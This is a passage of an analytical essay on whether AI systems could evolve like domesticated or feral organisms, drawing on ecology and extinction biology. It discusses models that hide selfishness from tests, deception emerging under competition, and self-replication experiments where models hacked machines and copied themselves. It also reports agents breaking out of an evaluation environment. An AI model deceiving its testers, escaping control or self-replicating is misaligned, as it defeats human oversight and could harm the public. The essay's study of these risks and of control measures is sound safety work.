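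Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would cut corners on safety. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition does not have to make a technology more dangerous, provided that customers want safety and that regulation and liability laws are strict.

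These conditions are hard to meet. Airline passengers share the risk of a crash, so they have a strong reason to care about safety when they choose a flight. But a company that uses a ruthless AI agent may keep the profits while other people suffer the harm. Regulators did protect people in a similar position, the neighbours of nuclear plants, but some analysts whom Boudry and Friederich cite think that regulation became excessive and significantly held back nuclear power. Countries in an arms race would be less willing to accept such a delay.

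Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two further differences. A reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, so regulators know what to check. General-purpose AI could cause harm in many more ways, some of which nobody has thought of. They reply that a wide range of uses also brings a wide range of tests and rules, and they see no reason why these would favour selfishness.

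The other difference is that engineers understand how aircraft and reactors work, but understand AI models poorly. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders were equally ignorant for most of history, knowing nothing about genes. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, and some new potato varieties were poisonous, but they could still choose which plants to grow again. This answers the claim that ignorance makes selection blind, but only if people can notice the defect. People who eat a poisonous potato soon fall ill, whereas a fault in an AI model might appear only in rare circumstances.

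### What breeders can and cannot see

This problem was one of the main issues in an exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Boudry argued in a letter that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller and colleagues replied that people can judge increasingly complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

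If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If people then use the model a billion times, it will fail about a thousand times. Testers could improve their chances by concentrating on the situations where failure is most likely, but only if they can guess what those situations are.

Answering in his essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that selecting by outward behaviour carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders did it for millennia. However, a dog that is dangerous once in a million encounters can hurt only a few people before its owner finds out, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

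Müller and colleagues also argue that developers face a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. They had already warned in their original paper that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that greater ability does not create a wish to escape. Chess computers have improved for decades and now play far better than any grandmaster, but they have not become harder to control.

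The chess example shows that ability and disobedience are separate traits. It is less reassuring about general-purpose systems, because knowledge of people and software could help a model mislead a programmer, whereas skill at chess does not. If a model tended to resist control, such knowledge would make that tendency more dangerous. Selection for ability could therefore increase the risk even if it did not make the tendency more common.

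Another objection is that many people can copy and modify openly available models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that this looks more like ecology than breeding. A company might select for docility, but later users might select for addictiveness or the ability to evade filters. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, which is how most crops and dog breeds came about. He thinks varied preferences make all AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type.

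That is a reasonable point about the average system, but having many developers also makes it more likely that at least one will release a dangerous system. If each of 1,000 developers has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Boudry himself thinks it plausible that feral AI is bound to appear at some point, through accident or malice.

### Systems that hide the traits people reject

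A clever system might work out what people are selecting for and hide any trait that would lead them to reject it. Hendrycks raised this possibility, and Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they answer that the objection may be circular, because it is meant to explain how AI systems become selfish, and a system would have a motive to hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish.

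They add that natural selection would be the cause only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers didn't notice and select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They acknowledge that a system that acquired a hidden motive in some other way could still cause a catastrophe, but natural selection would not be the explanation.

The circularity reply succeeds against the claim that deception explains how selfishness first arose, but it does not show that testing would remove selfishness that arose in another way, such as by accident during training. Suppose that 1% of candidate models are openly selfish and another 0.1% are selfish but hide it. A test that catches 99% of the first kind and none of the second greatly reduces the number of selfish models, but the share of them that hide their selfishness rises from one in 11 before the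 test to ten in 11 among those that pass.

The test has not made hidden selfishness much more common overall, since about 0.1% of the models still have it. For that share to grow, hiding must give a model some further advantage over honest ones. Suppose a deceptive model is 5% more likely than an honest one to have successors if nobody catches it, and has none if somebody does. Deceptive models then become more common only if people catch fewer than about 5% of them. If the advantage is 50%, that threshold rises to a third.

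Some evidence suggests that deception can spread without anyone deliberately introducing it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly revised themselves while competing for bids, and competitive pressure caused deceptive strategies to emerge, intensify and become stable. Harris's model of self-designing AI likewise predicts that selection will favour deception if it increases fitness. Neither result shows how often deception would be advantageous in the market, where developers can retrain a system they catch deceiving.

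Boudry thinks they do this often enough to make deception a disadvantage. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that companies are racing to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want, and that newer models score better on tests of it. The scores are encouraging, but they measure outward behaviour and would also rise if models became better at recognising tests, so they cannot settle this question.

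In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and argues that today's language models don't really deceive anyone. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no conscious intentions either, but the genes for those patterns spread when the patterns fool predators. He says that a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it misleads people. It produces deceptive text because it has learned from human writing, just as it can profess love without feeling any.

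Developers decide which models to keep and build on partly from tests and users' reactions. If misleading answers get better ratings, the tendency to give them can persist in later models, whether or not any copy has a motive. This is the kind of feedback loop that Boudry says is missing, though he may be right about an individual copy in the middle of a conversation. People can break the loop by changing what they reward.

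### What training selects

Boudry takes part of his case from the engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*. Drexler's argument is about what gets selected. An animal that fails to survive long enough to reproduce passes nothing on, so evolution shaped all of an animal's abilities around survival and reproduction. AI developers instead select among parts and methods:

- Parameters, also called weights, which training adjusts to reduce errors on a model's tasks.
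- Architectures, the overall designs of models, which researchers keep if they learn efficiently.
- Training procedures and collections of data, which developers keep if they reliably lead to useful systems.

None of these choices rewards a system for continuing to exist. Even a poor intermediate version of a model is useful during training, because its errors show how to adjust the parameters, whereas an organism that dies young contributes nothing further to its species. It may also be unclear what counts as an individual, because an application can run dozens of specialised models for one task and then stop them. Separate copies of a system can also pool what they learn, so that knowledge persists even though no particular copy does.

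Drexler concludes that AI systems are responsive by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role. He does not think drives for survival or power come with intelligence. He accepts that a system could reason about survival, or imitate people who value it, but regards these as learned patterns that developers can modify.

The argument is a good one against assuming that any intelligent system must resemble an animal, but it gives less reason to think that selection on parts is harmless. The gene variants that Lewontin described in house mice are also parts, and they spread despite making some mice sterile. A training method could similarly spread because companies found its products hard to give up, regardless of how those products affected users. Selection would then favour a kind of persistence, even though no individual system was trying to persist.

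Drexler allows for much of this in a note. He lists several ways self-preserving behaviour could arise, including trial-and-error training in an environment, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure on AI systems and companies. He calls the result contingent agency, because it depends on particular conditions that people can change. His disagreement with Hendrycks is smaller than his title suggests, since Hendrycks expects economic pressure to be hard to change.

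Drexler worries more about AI systems that please people too well. Companies selected social media algorithms for their ability to hold users' attention, and he blames those algorithms for addiction and polarisation. He expects similar pressure to produce AI systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want, while undermining people's judgement and values. This harm would come through domestication, as when breeders choose flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe.

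### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The case for calling AI domesticated has assumed that models don't reproduce unless people copy them, but tests in 2025 and 2026 have weakened that assumption. Between April 2024 and February 2025, leading companies reported that their models could do only a few of the tasks involved in self-copying. Pan and colleagues then reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) that a range of AI systems could complete the whole process in their tests.

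In those earlier tests, the systems already had access to the place where they put the copy. Air and colleagues tested models without that access in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Three openly available models each broke into a deliberately vulnerable test machine and copied themselves there in full, and the copies then did the same to other machines. One of the smaller models succeeded in 33% of trials, as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while the older GPT-5 never succeeded.

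Anthropic reported further tests in October 2026. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the company simplified the task by removing some security steps, and found that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could replicate from start to finish, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to do so. Anthropic's researchers still thought that small models might be only months away from copying themselves onto cheap household devices. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics mainly object that the experiments did not demonstrate self-replication, because they were too simple and the model in control ran on other hardware.

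That objection matters for the smallest devices, but it does not affect Air and colleagues' result, since their models transferred themselves completely each time. Together, the tests show that capable models can copy themselves under favourable conditions and that this ability is improving quickly, but not how long the copies would last on networks whose owners were looking for them.

A self-copying program spreads only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone deletes it, just as an epidemic grows only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. If a third of attempts succeed, each copy needs to make more than three attempts on average before someone deletes it. If each copy got only one attempt, the chance of the chain lasting five generations would be about 0.4%. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without stopping every attempt,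 but they have to find copies faster than new ones appear.

During an OpenAI evaluation, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, acting outside the limits their developers intended. A reader of Boudry's essay argued that this erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. But the agents would have gone feral only if copies of their model had kept running and multiplying where OpenAI could not stop them.

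### From copying to evolution

Müller and colleagues cite the experiments by Pan's and Air's teams as evidence that the threat is close. They say that self-copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes possible a transition to uncontrolled evolution, their ecosystem scenario.

For that transition, the copies would also need heritable differences in their ability to replicate, a condition that *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* applies to replicating systems in general. Computers make few random copying errors and can correct most of them, so these differences would more likely come from fine-tuning, inherited notes or rewritten instructions.

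Selection would then take time. Suppose a million copies are running, and one of them no longer tends to obey people, which lets it spread 10% faster per generation. If its line doesn't die out early by chance, its descendants will make up half the population after about 145 generations. That would take nearly five months if a generation lasted a day, and 12 years if it lasted a month. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 1,400 generations. Throughout this period, the population would have to survive people's attempts to delete it.

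A reader of Boudry's earlier essay pointed out that feral dogs still behave more like pets than like wolves, because they start from traits that people selected. Feral AI would likewise start with whatever obedience its developers had trained into it. The figures above suggest that this would only delay the change, unless obedience helped the copies spread.

The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry rejects the comparison by pointing to the need for many generations. The virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew how new animal diseases could arise and could have limited the danger with stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone could have foreseen all the possible routes.

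His contrast with the virus holds for evolved drives. But developers have already given AI models abilities that evolution would take a very long time to produce, such as writing software and finding weaknesses in it. An escaped model could use these abilities to do serious damage before evolution had changed it at all, much as an accidentally released computer virus can.

Boudry expects an arms race in that case, like the one with existing computer viruses. Some of those viruses alter their own code, but none has ever caused a truly catastrophic outcome. He thinks people will need docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones. This could work if the defenders' systems are at least as capable and have more computing power, which is likely while people control most of the world's computers.

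### Rules for keeping control

The two sides are closer on policy than on the size of the threat. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that people who invoke it often ignore the harm of doing without a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. Boudry is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

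To enforce a ban, regulators need some way to recognise what it forbids. Rana and Singh, who joined the exchange on July 10, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Their example is an agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it works, and can combine these changes with updates to the underlying model. Such an agent can change a lot between official releases, so a test of the original version may soon be out of date.

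Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering each system's instructions, memory, tools and reward models, as well as its modified and merged versions. Developers could release an agent only if it could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. An independent log would record risky actions, and the developer would have to show that the agent still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. They summarise the aim as asking not only how capable a system is but also whether it can "become a lineage".

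These conditions are more practical than a general demand for human control, because an inspector could check most of them. But they are mainly yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't say how much inherited variation is too much. One useful measure would be the average number of working copies an agent can make without human help, since a population cannot sustain itself if that number stays below one.

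Copying is hardest to control when models are openly available. Developers on Hugging Face often drop a model's licence terms when they modify it, and they could drop its lineage records just as easily. Revoking a signature stops an agent only on computers that check signatures. Once a model that can copy itself is public, its original developer no longer decides who runs it, so these tests are most effective before anyone publishes the model.

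## Whether machines would displace humans as one species displaces another

Even if people lost control over the copying of AI systems, and selection then made those systems thoroughly selfish, people would not necessarily lose out. Selection changes the mix of variants within a population, so a selfish AI system succeeds by outgrowing other AI systems. The effect on people depends on competition between populations, meaning how much the whole population of machines takes from people or gives them.

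Selfishness could make the machines weaker rivals to people, just as selfish agents slow the growth of the company that runs them. Machines could also crowd people out without any selection for selfishness, if their owners kept building more of them on land that people needed for food.

### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed the standard model of two competing species in the 1920s. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives it as

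dx₁/dt = r₁·x₁·(1 − x₁/K₁ − a₁₂·x₂/K₁)

dx₂/dt = r₂·x₂·(1 − x₂/K₂ − a₂₁·x₁/K₂)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations grow or shrink. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) uses Britain's squirrels as an example. The native red squirrel and the grey squirrel, which people introduced, live in the same hardwood forests and on the same resources. If x₁ is the number of red squirrels and x₂ the number of grey ones, the other terms mean the following:

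- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each species grows when both are rare.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers of each species that the forest could support if the other were absent.
- a₁₂ and a₂₁ are the competition coefficients. If a₁₂ is 0.5, one more grey squirrel holds back the reds half as much as one more red squirrel would. The effect of reds on greys is a₂₁.

Suppose a forest could support 100 reds or 120 greys, and both coefficients are 0.9. A full population of greys then affects the reds as much as 108 extra reds would, which is more than the forest can support, so any remaining reds decline. A full population of reds affects the greys only as much as 90 extra greys would, so the greys can still increase. The greys eventually replace the reds.

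If both coefficients are 0.5, a full population of greys counts as only 60 reds, and a full population of reds as only 50 greys. Either species can therefore increase when it is rare, and the populations settle at about 53 reds and 93 greys. In general, both species survive if a₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂ and a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁.

*Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) describes two other possibilities. When each species strongly suppresses the other, the result depends on their starting numbers. With both coefficients at 1.5, a few members of either species could not invade a forest full of the other. When both coefficients are negative, the species help each other. With both at −0.2, the populations would settle at about 129 reds and 146 greys, each more than the forest could support of that species alone.

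The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the condition for coexistence. If this model applies, how fast AI systems can copy themselves affects how soon people would feel the competition, but not whether people could survive it. Copying speed could decide the outcome only in cases where starting numbers matter, and in those cases people have a large head start.

### Energy, land and computing power

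In the equations, x₁ can stand for the number of people and x₂ for the number of machines that run AI. K₁ is then the number of people that the available land and energy could support if machines used none, and K₂ is the number of machines that could run if people used none. People and machines compete less directly for computing power than for land and energy, because people can live without it while AI programs need it to run. If AI systems took all of it, people would lose services, but their lives would be in danger only where food, water or medical care depended on computers.

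Suppose a hectare of farmland can either grow food for 35 people or hold enough solar panels to run 100 machines. Each machine displaces 0.35 people, so a₁₂ is 0.35. If the world's farmland could feed ten billion people, about 29 billion of these machines would use all the land needed to feed them. If nine-tenths of the machines got their power from deserts instead, the average value of a₁₂ would fall to 0.035, and the same effect would take about 290 billion machines. Weak competition therefore protects people only if something limits the number of machines.

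Both coefficients are probably negative at present. Tractors, fertiliser plants and computers help people produce more food, and machines depend on people to mine materials, make chips and repair power lines. The equations treat the coefficients as constants, but they would change as machines became able to maintain themselves. If machines stopped needing people, a₂₁ would no longer be negative, and if they expanded onto farmland, a₁₂ could become positive.

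### How often introduced species eliminate natives by competition

Ecologists have a lot of evidence on what happens when a new competitor arrives, because people have moved so many species around the world. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet from an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research, counts more than 37,000 established alien species. About a tenth of them, more than 3,500, are invasive species with documented harmful effects. But invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Invasive Alien Species*.

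But competition seems to have caused few of these extinctions. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded from theory and data that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss and interactions such as predation. Sax and Gaines, in *Species Invasions and Extinction*, found that introduced predators had wiped out many native animals on islands, while competition from introduced plants had wiped out few native plants. Oceanic islands now have about as many naturalised plant species as native ones, so most newcomers have added to the native flora instead of replacing it.

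New Zealand shows the same contrast. Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, report that almost half of its flora is alien, while predatory mammals have been a major problem for native birds that evolved without them. Worldwide, invasive species have driven birds extinct mainly by preying on them, according to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, which lists rats, cats and Guam's brown tree snake as the most damaging. Even the squirrel example involves more than competition, because grey squirrels carry a virus that kills red ones.

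Competition does a lot of harm short of extinction. In IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, competition accounts for 24% of documented harm to native species and predation for 18%. *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity* reports that competition is the most frequently recorded way invasive insects cause harm. Some displacements may also be too slow to have appeared in extinction counts. In *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale*, researchers grew an American cocklebur beside its declining Old World relative for two years. The native plants grew less and produced fewer ripe fruits, so competition may be one reason for their decline.

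The evidence about predators is not always conclusive either. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* questions part of the case that these predators caused extinctions in Australia, but notes that extinctions may have been concentrated among mammals of the size they hunt, which it considers suggestive.

*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) explains why competition might become more dangerous. Mass migrations of species in prehistoric times caused few, if any, extinctions through competition. One explanation is that every species faces trade-offs. A plant that puts more into spreading its seeds, for example, has less left for competing where they land, so no species is best everywhere. But people can help a plant escape this trade-off by sowing it year after year and importing it without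 its pests and diseases.

Catford and colleagues modelled 20 plant species that could coexist because the weaker competitors were better at colonising empty ground. They gave the tenth-best competitor a continuing supply of seed from outside. A small supply eventually eliminated three of the ten weaker species, and larger supplies eliminated five or seven, depending on the amount. These species became gradually rarer before they died out. When the extra supply was temporary, most of the populations could eventually recover.

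AI is more like these cultivated plants than an ordinary invader. Companies build and repair the machines, and keep supplying more of them even where the machines could not sustain themselves. This could make AI a more dangerous competitor than most introduced species, but people could also stop the supply while the machines still depended on it.

The record of invasions is therefore good evidence against assuming that a better competitor usually eliminates a weaker one. But it gives little reason to expect people to survive if machines killed them deliberately or changed the environment they live in. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* lists the spread of farming as a major cause of extinctions, although farmers didn't have to compete with birds for food or intend to harm them. If machines covered fields with solar panels, people's situation would be more like that of the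 birds than that of the red squirrels.

It is also unclear whether people are more like island species or mainland ones. IPBES reports that 90% of the global extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause happened on islands. People live on every continent and in almost every climate, so losing one local population would not make them extinct. But if a competitor spread over the whole Earth, there would be no unaffected region from which people could return.

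### Dependence, trade and ownership

The Lotka-Volterra equations leave out trade, one of several things that people and machines could do but squirrels cannot. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make ten repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. If the person makes one repair in exchange for five reports, the person saves four hours. The machine also gains, because writing five reports takes it three minutes and making the repair would have taken six.

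This shows that people could still have useful work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. A repair is worth at most the six minutes of machine time it saves. If machines are scarce, their time could be expensive and wages could be high. But if companies can build and run as many machines as they like for 50 cents an hour each, nobody will pay a person more than 5 cents for an hour's work. That would buy ten reports, which is better than writing one, but it might not buy a meal. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because the work no longer paid for their feed.

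*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy in which machines could displace people. Entertainment and other products of mental work might become very cheap, while machines bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities. The paper also gives a simplified model in which wages rise at first, as automation makes the remaining workers more productive, and then collapse before machines can do every job. Rising wages during the early years of AI would therefore not be good evidence that wages will stay high.

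Unlike horses, people own things. Landowners benefit when machines bid up the price of land, and shareholders in the companies that run the machines benefit when machines replace workers. People without property would need a share of this income through taxes and public payments. All of this depends on courts, police and armies continuing to enforce people's claims.

People can also notice a competitor and act against it. IPBES counts 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands over the past century, 88% of them successful. But eradication works best against small, slow-spreading populations in isolated places. IPBES considers management largely ineffective once a species has established itself in the sea or in connected waterways. Software on the internet is more like a species in connected water than one on an island, and it might also be able to anticipate what people would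 do.

These omissions mostly make the equations overstate the threat to people, at least in the near future. They also suggest that the danger would begin with people losing bargaining power, well before any decline in their numbers.

### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot work without human labour and thought. If AI replaced both, institutions would lose much of their reason to serve people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

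States illustrate how this might happen. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives citizens leverage. A government that could tax the profits of AI companies and use AI for policing would need its citizens less and could more easily resist their protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful, but other things also keep governments responsive. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

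They also argue that fixing one institution can put more strain on another. If machines took most jobs, a government could pay everyone an income, but people would depend on that government after losing much of their leverage over it. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3%. After 70 years, AI systems would control half of all wealth, although people would be almost eight times as rich as before. But if land and energy prices rose by 5% a year, people's wealth would buy only about a quarter as much land and energy as at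 the start.

Very little of this requires natural selection. A manager can replace workers to save money, and a government can stop listening to citizens it no longer needs, even if neither has a rival. Kulveit and colleagues do rely on selection when they claim that those who resist the pressure to use AI will eventually lose their place to those who do not. But this requires only that less successful competitors disappear or copy more successful ones, and an advantage as large as halved costs could spread that way even among a few dozen competitors.

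Selection plays a larger part in their account of culture. An ideology that destroyed the communities holding it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could be. If AI systems could preserve and spread ideas without people, even an ideology that harmed everyone who held it could persist. Selection between large groups is slow, though, so this protection was probably never very strong.

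*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress would continue without interruption while people lost influence. The objection is serious because mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt the investment and supply chains on which AI depends. An interruption would help people keep their influence only if they used the time to change the incentives. Otherwise, companies could resume automation once conditions improved. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so earlier automation did not have the effect they fear from AI.

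### Merger into one evolutionary individual

People and machines might also combine into something new. Biologists use the term "evolutionary transition in individuality" for when independent organisms become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, the complex cells of plants and animals began as a partnership between two microbes. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises a proposal by the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that people could similarly become components of an entity that AI coordinates. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a version in which people would provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

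Dependence alone would not be enough for this. As *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out, the members of a society can become unable to live without one another while the society itself still does not reproduce. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, applies the same test to three possible relationships between people and AI:

- AI that persists without reproducing, as today's large models do when companies retrain and update them. It can affect which people have more children, but selection still acts on people, because the combination of person and AI has no offspring.
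- AI that reproduces and evolves independently, then forms partnerships with people. This requires selection among AI systems, and then selection among partnerships, to bring their interests into line.
- AI that children inherit from their parents. If each child received a system derived from those its parents used, families would differ in their combinations of people and AI, and selection could act on the combinations.

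*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how an outside rule can make two partners evolve as a unit. Researchers put mixtures of red and green fluorescent bacteria into 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the mixtures closest to equal numbers of red and green, both kinds persisted. For humans and AI, the outside rule could be a law that gave every child a copy of its parents' AI. Rainey expects selection to then make the partners increasingly dependent on each other until they no longer needed the law.

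But selection on families would be slow. Thirty-five human generations take almost 900 years, and a combination that left 10% more descendants per generation than its rivals would need about 2,400 years to go from 1% of the population to 99%. AI would change beyond recognition in that time. If people and AI become inseparable within this century, laws, markets and habits will be the main causes, and natural selection will contribute very little.

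Businesses could change faster. Rainey suggests that AI could solve the copying problem Yudkowsky raised by storing a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a form that people could copy. A successful business could then produce close copies of itself, each recruiting its own staff. Competition would favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and they would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI's decisions.

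The partners in such a merger may not end up equal. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to its nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried and calls such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" because many earlier ones also involved a loss of autonomy.

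Mitochondria have at least survived, because cells need them, but Kaczynski expected the human part of any hybrid to last only until a machine could do its work more cheaply. Whether he is right depends on how the hybrid reproduces. A family that passes AI from parent to child would die out without its human members, but a business that copies itself and hires its staff could replace them all with machines and keep spreading.

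## Why small populations of organisms die out, and whether this applies to a few large systems

Small populations are especially likely to die out, even without losing to a competitor. Kaczynski's comparison of global systems with large animals relies on this. In a footnote to the 2011 essay, he writes that very large animals may number only in the thousands per generation, and that such species, including mammoths and giant sloths, have proved far more vulnerable to extinction.

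The comparison would support his claim about small numbers only if large animals died out because there were too few of them for selection to work well, and not for some other reason connected with their size.

### Body size, slow breeding and hunting

Large animals have fared worse. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammals with an average adult weight of at least a tonne, of which only 11 survived to AD 1000. Larger living mammals also face a higher risk of extinction. In 2005 Marcel Cardillo and colleagues found that the dangers to species under 3 kg come largely from their environment, while body mass adds to the danger for larger species, according to Imperial College London's *Multiple causes of high extinction risk in large mammal species*. A later analysis, *Geography of current and future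 global mammal extinction risk*, found higher risk above about 8.6 kg.

Large mammals are prone to extinction partly because they breed slowly. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* cites studies that link slow reproduction to extinction risk in living mammals and those that died out during the last ice age. Suppose hunters kill 5% of a species each year on top of natural deaths. If the species can grow by at most 3% a year without hunting, it shrinks by about 2% a year, and a million animals become a hundred in about 460 years. Starting with ten million would add only about 115 years. A species that can grow by 50% a year would easily make up the losses.

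Hunters may have made matters worse by killing females, since the number of young depends mostly on the number of females. *Ice Age humans preferred hunting female woolly mammoths* (Baisas, 2026) reports a study of DNA from 521 mammoths. Remains from natural settings were 66% male, while those from large bone deposits near human settlements were 70% female.

Felisa Smith and colleagues compiled data on almost 6,000 species over the past 125,000 years to test whether large mammals have always been more likely to die out. According to Stanford University's *When did humans start influencing biodiversity?*, the largest species disappeared from each continent as humans and their relatives spread, and no earlier mass extinction or change of climate had depended so strongly on size. Smith concludes that the pattern is a mark of human activity rather than a general feature of mammal evolution. Svenning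 and colleagues also find strong evidence for human pressure and little for climate as a major cause. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 large species that are still alive. It reports that the populations of 91% of them declined, that the largest species declined most, and that the timing fits the spread of humans better than changes in climate.

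Some evidence does suggest that large species are more vulnerable in general. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* describes a large fossil dataset in which large mammal species typically died out sooner than small ones. But that tendency cannot explain why recent losses were so concentrated among large species, a pattern Svenning and colleagues consider unique in the past 66 million years. Mammoths are also a poor example of a rare species, since *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* describes them as among the most numerous large plant-eaters of North America and Siberia.

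Kaczynski could reply that large animals died out because they evolved defences against hunters too slowly. This is plausible because a species with long generations goes through few rounds of selection in a thousand years. It might also help explain why Africa, where large animals had lived with humans and their ancestors the longest, lost fewer species than Australia or the Americas. But this argument is about generation length, so it would apply to large populations as much as to small ones.

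### How small numbers endanger a population

Small populations face additional dangers. *Stochastic extinction* (Tremblay, 2026) distinguishes environmental fluctuations, which can threaten even large populations, from chance variation in births, deaths and inheritance, which matters most in small ones.

The simplest of these accidents is a run of deaths. In a basic model, individuals reproduce and die independently of one another, and each leaves R offspring on average. If R is greater than 1, a population that starts with n individuals eventually dies out with probability

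(1/R)ⁿ

If R is 1.1, so that the population tends to grow by 10% per generation, the probability of extinction is 47% for eight individuals, 0.9% for 50 and less than 0.01% for 100. The model ignores sex, so it understates the risk. If only four calves are born in a generation, there is a one in eight chance that they are all the same sex.

Inbreeding causes harm because relatives often carry the same faulty genes. Many faulty genes do damage only when an animal inherits them from both parents. If 1% of the copies of a gene in a population are faulty, an animal with unrelated parents has a one in 10,000 chance of inheriting two. If its parents are siblings, the chance is about 26 in 10,000. *Trapped in the extinction vortex?* describes inbreeding as a more immediate threat than the other genetic problems of small populations, which take many generations to develop.

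One of those slower problems is the loss of genetic variation through drift. A population with an effective size of N loses about 1/(2N) of its variation per generation, which is 6% for eight animals and less than 0.2% for 300. The loss may do no harm until conditions change. *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* describes an experiment in which populations were exposed to a challenging environment for six generations. All the genetically diverse populations survived, but several that had been through a bottleneck (a period of very small numbers) died out.

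Small populations can also die out from a build-up of mildly harmful mutations, which selection cannot reliably remove when numbers are low. If these mutations lower fitness enough to shrink the population, selection weakens further and more of them accumulate, a process biologists call mutational meltdown. It can also start in larger populations. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) studies it as a possible way to treat viral infections, using drugs that make the virus mutate faster.

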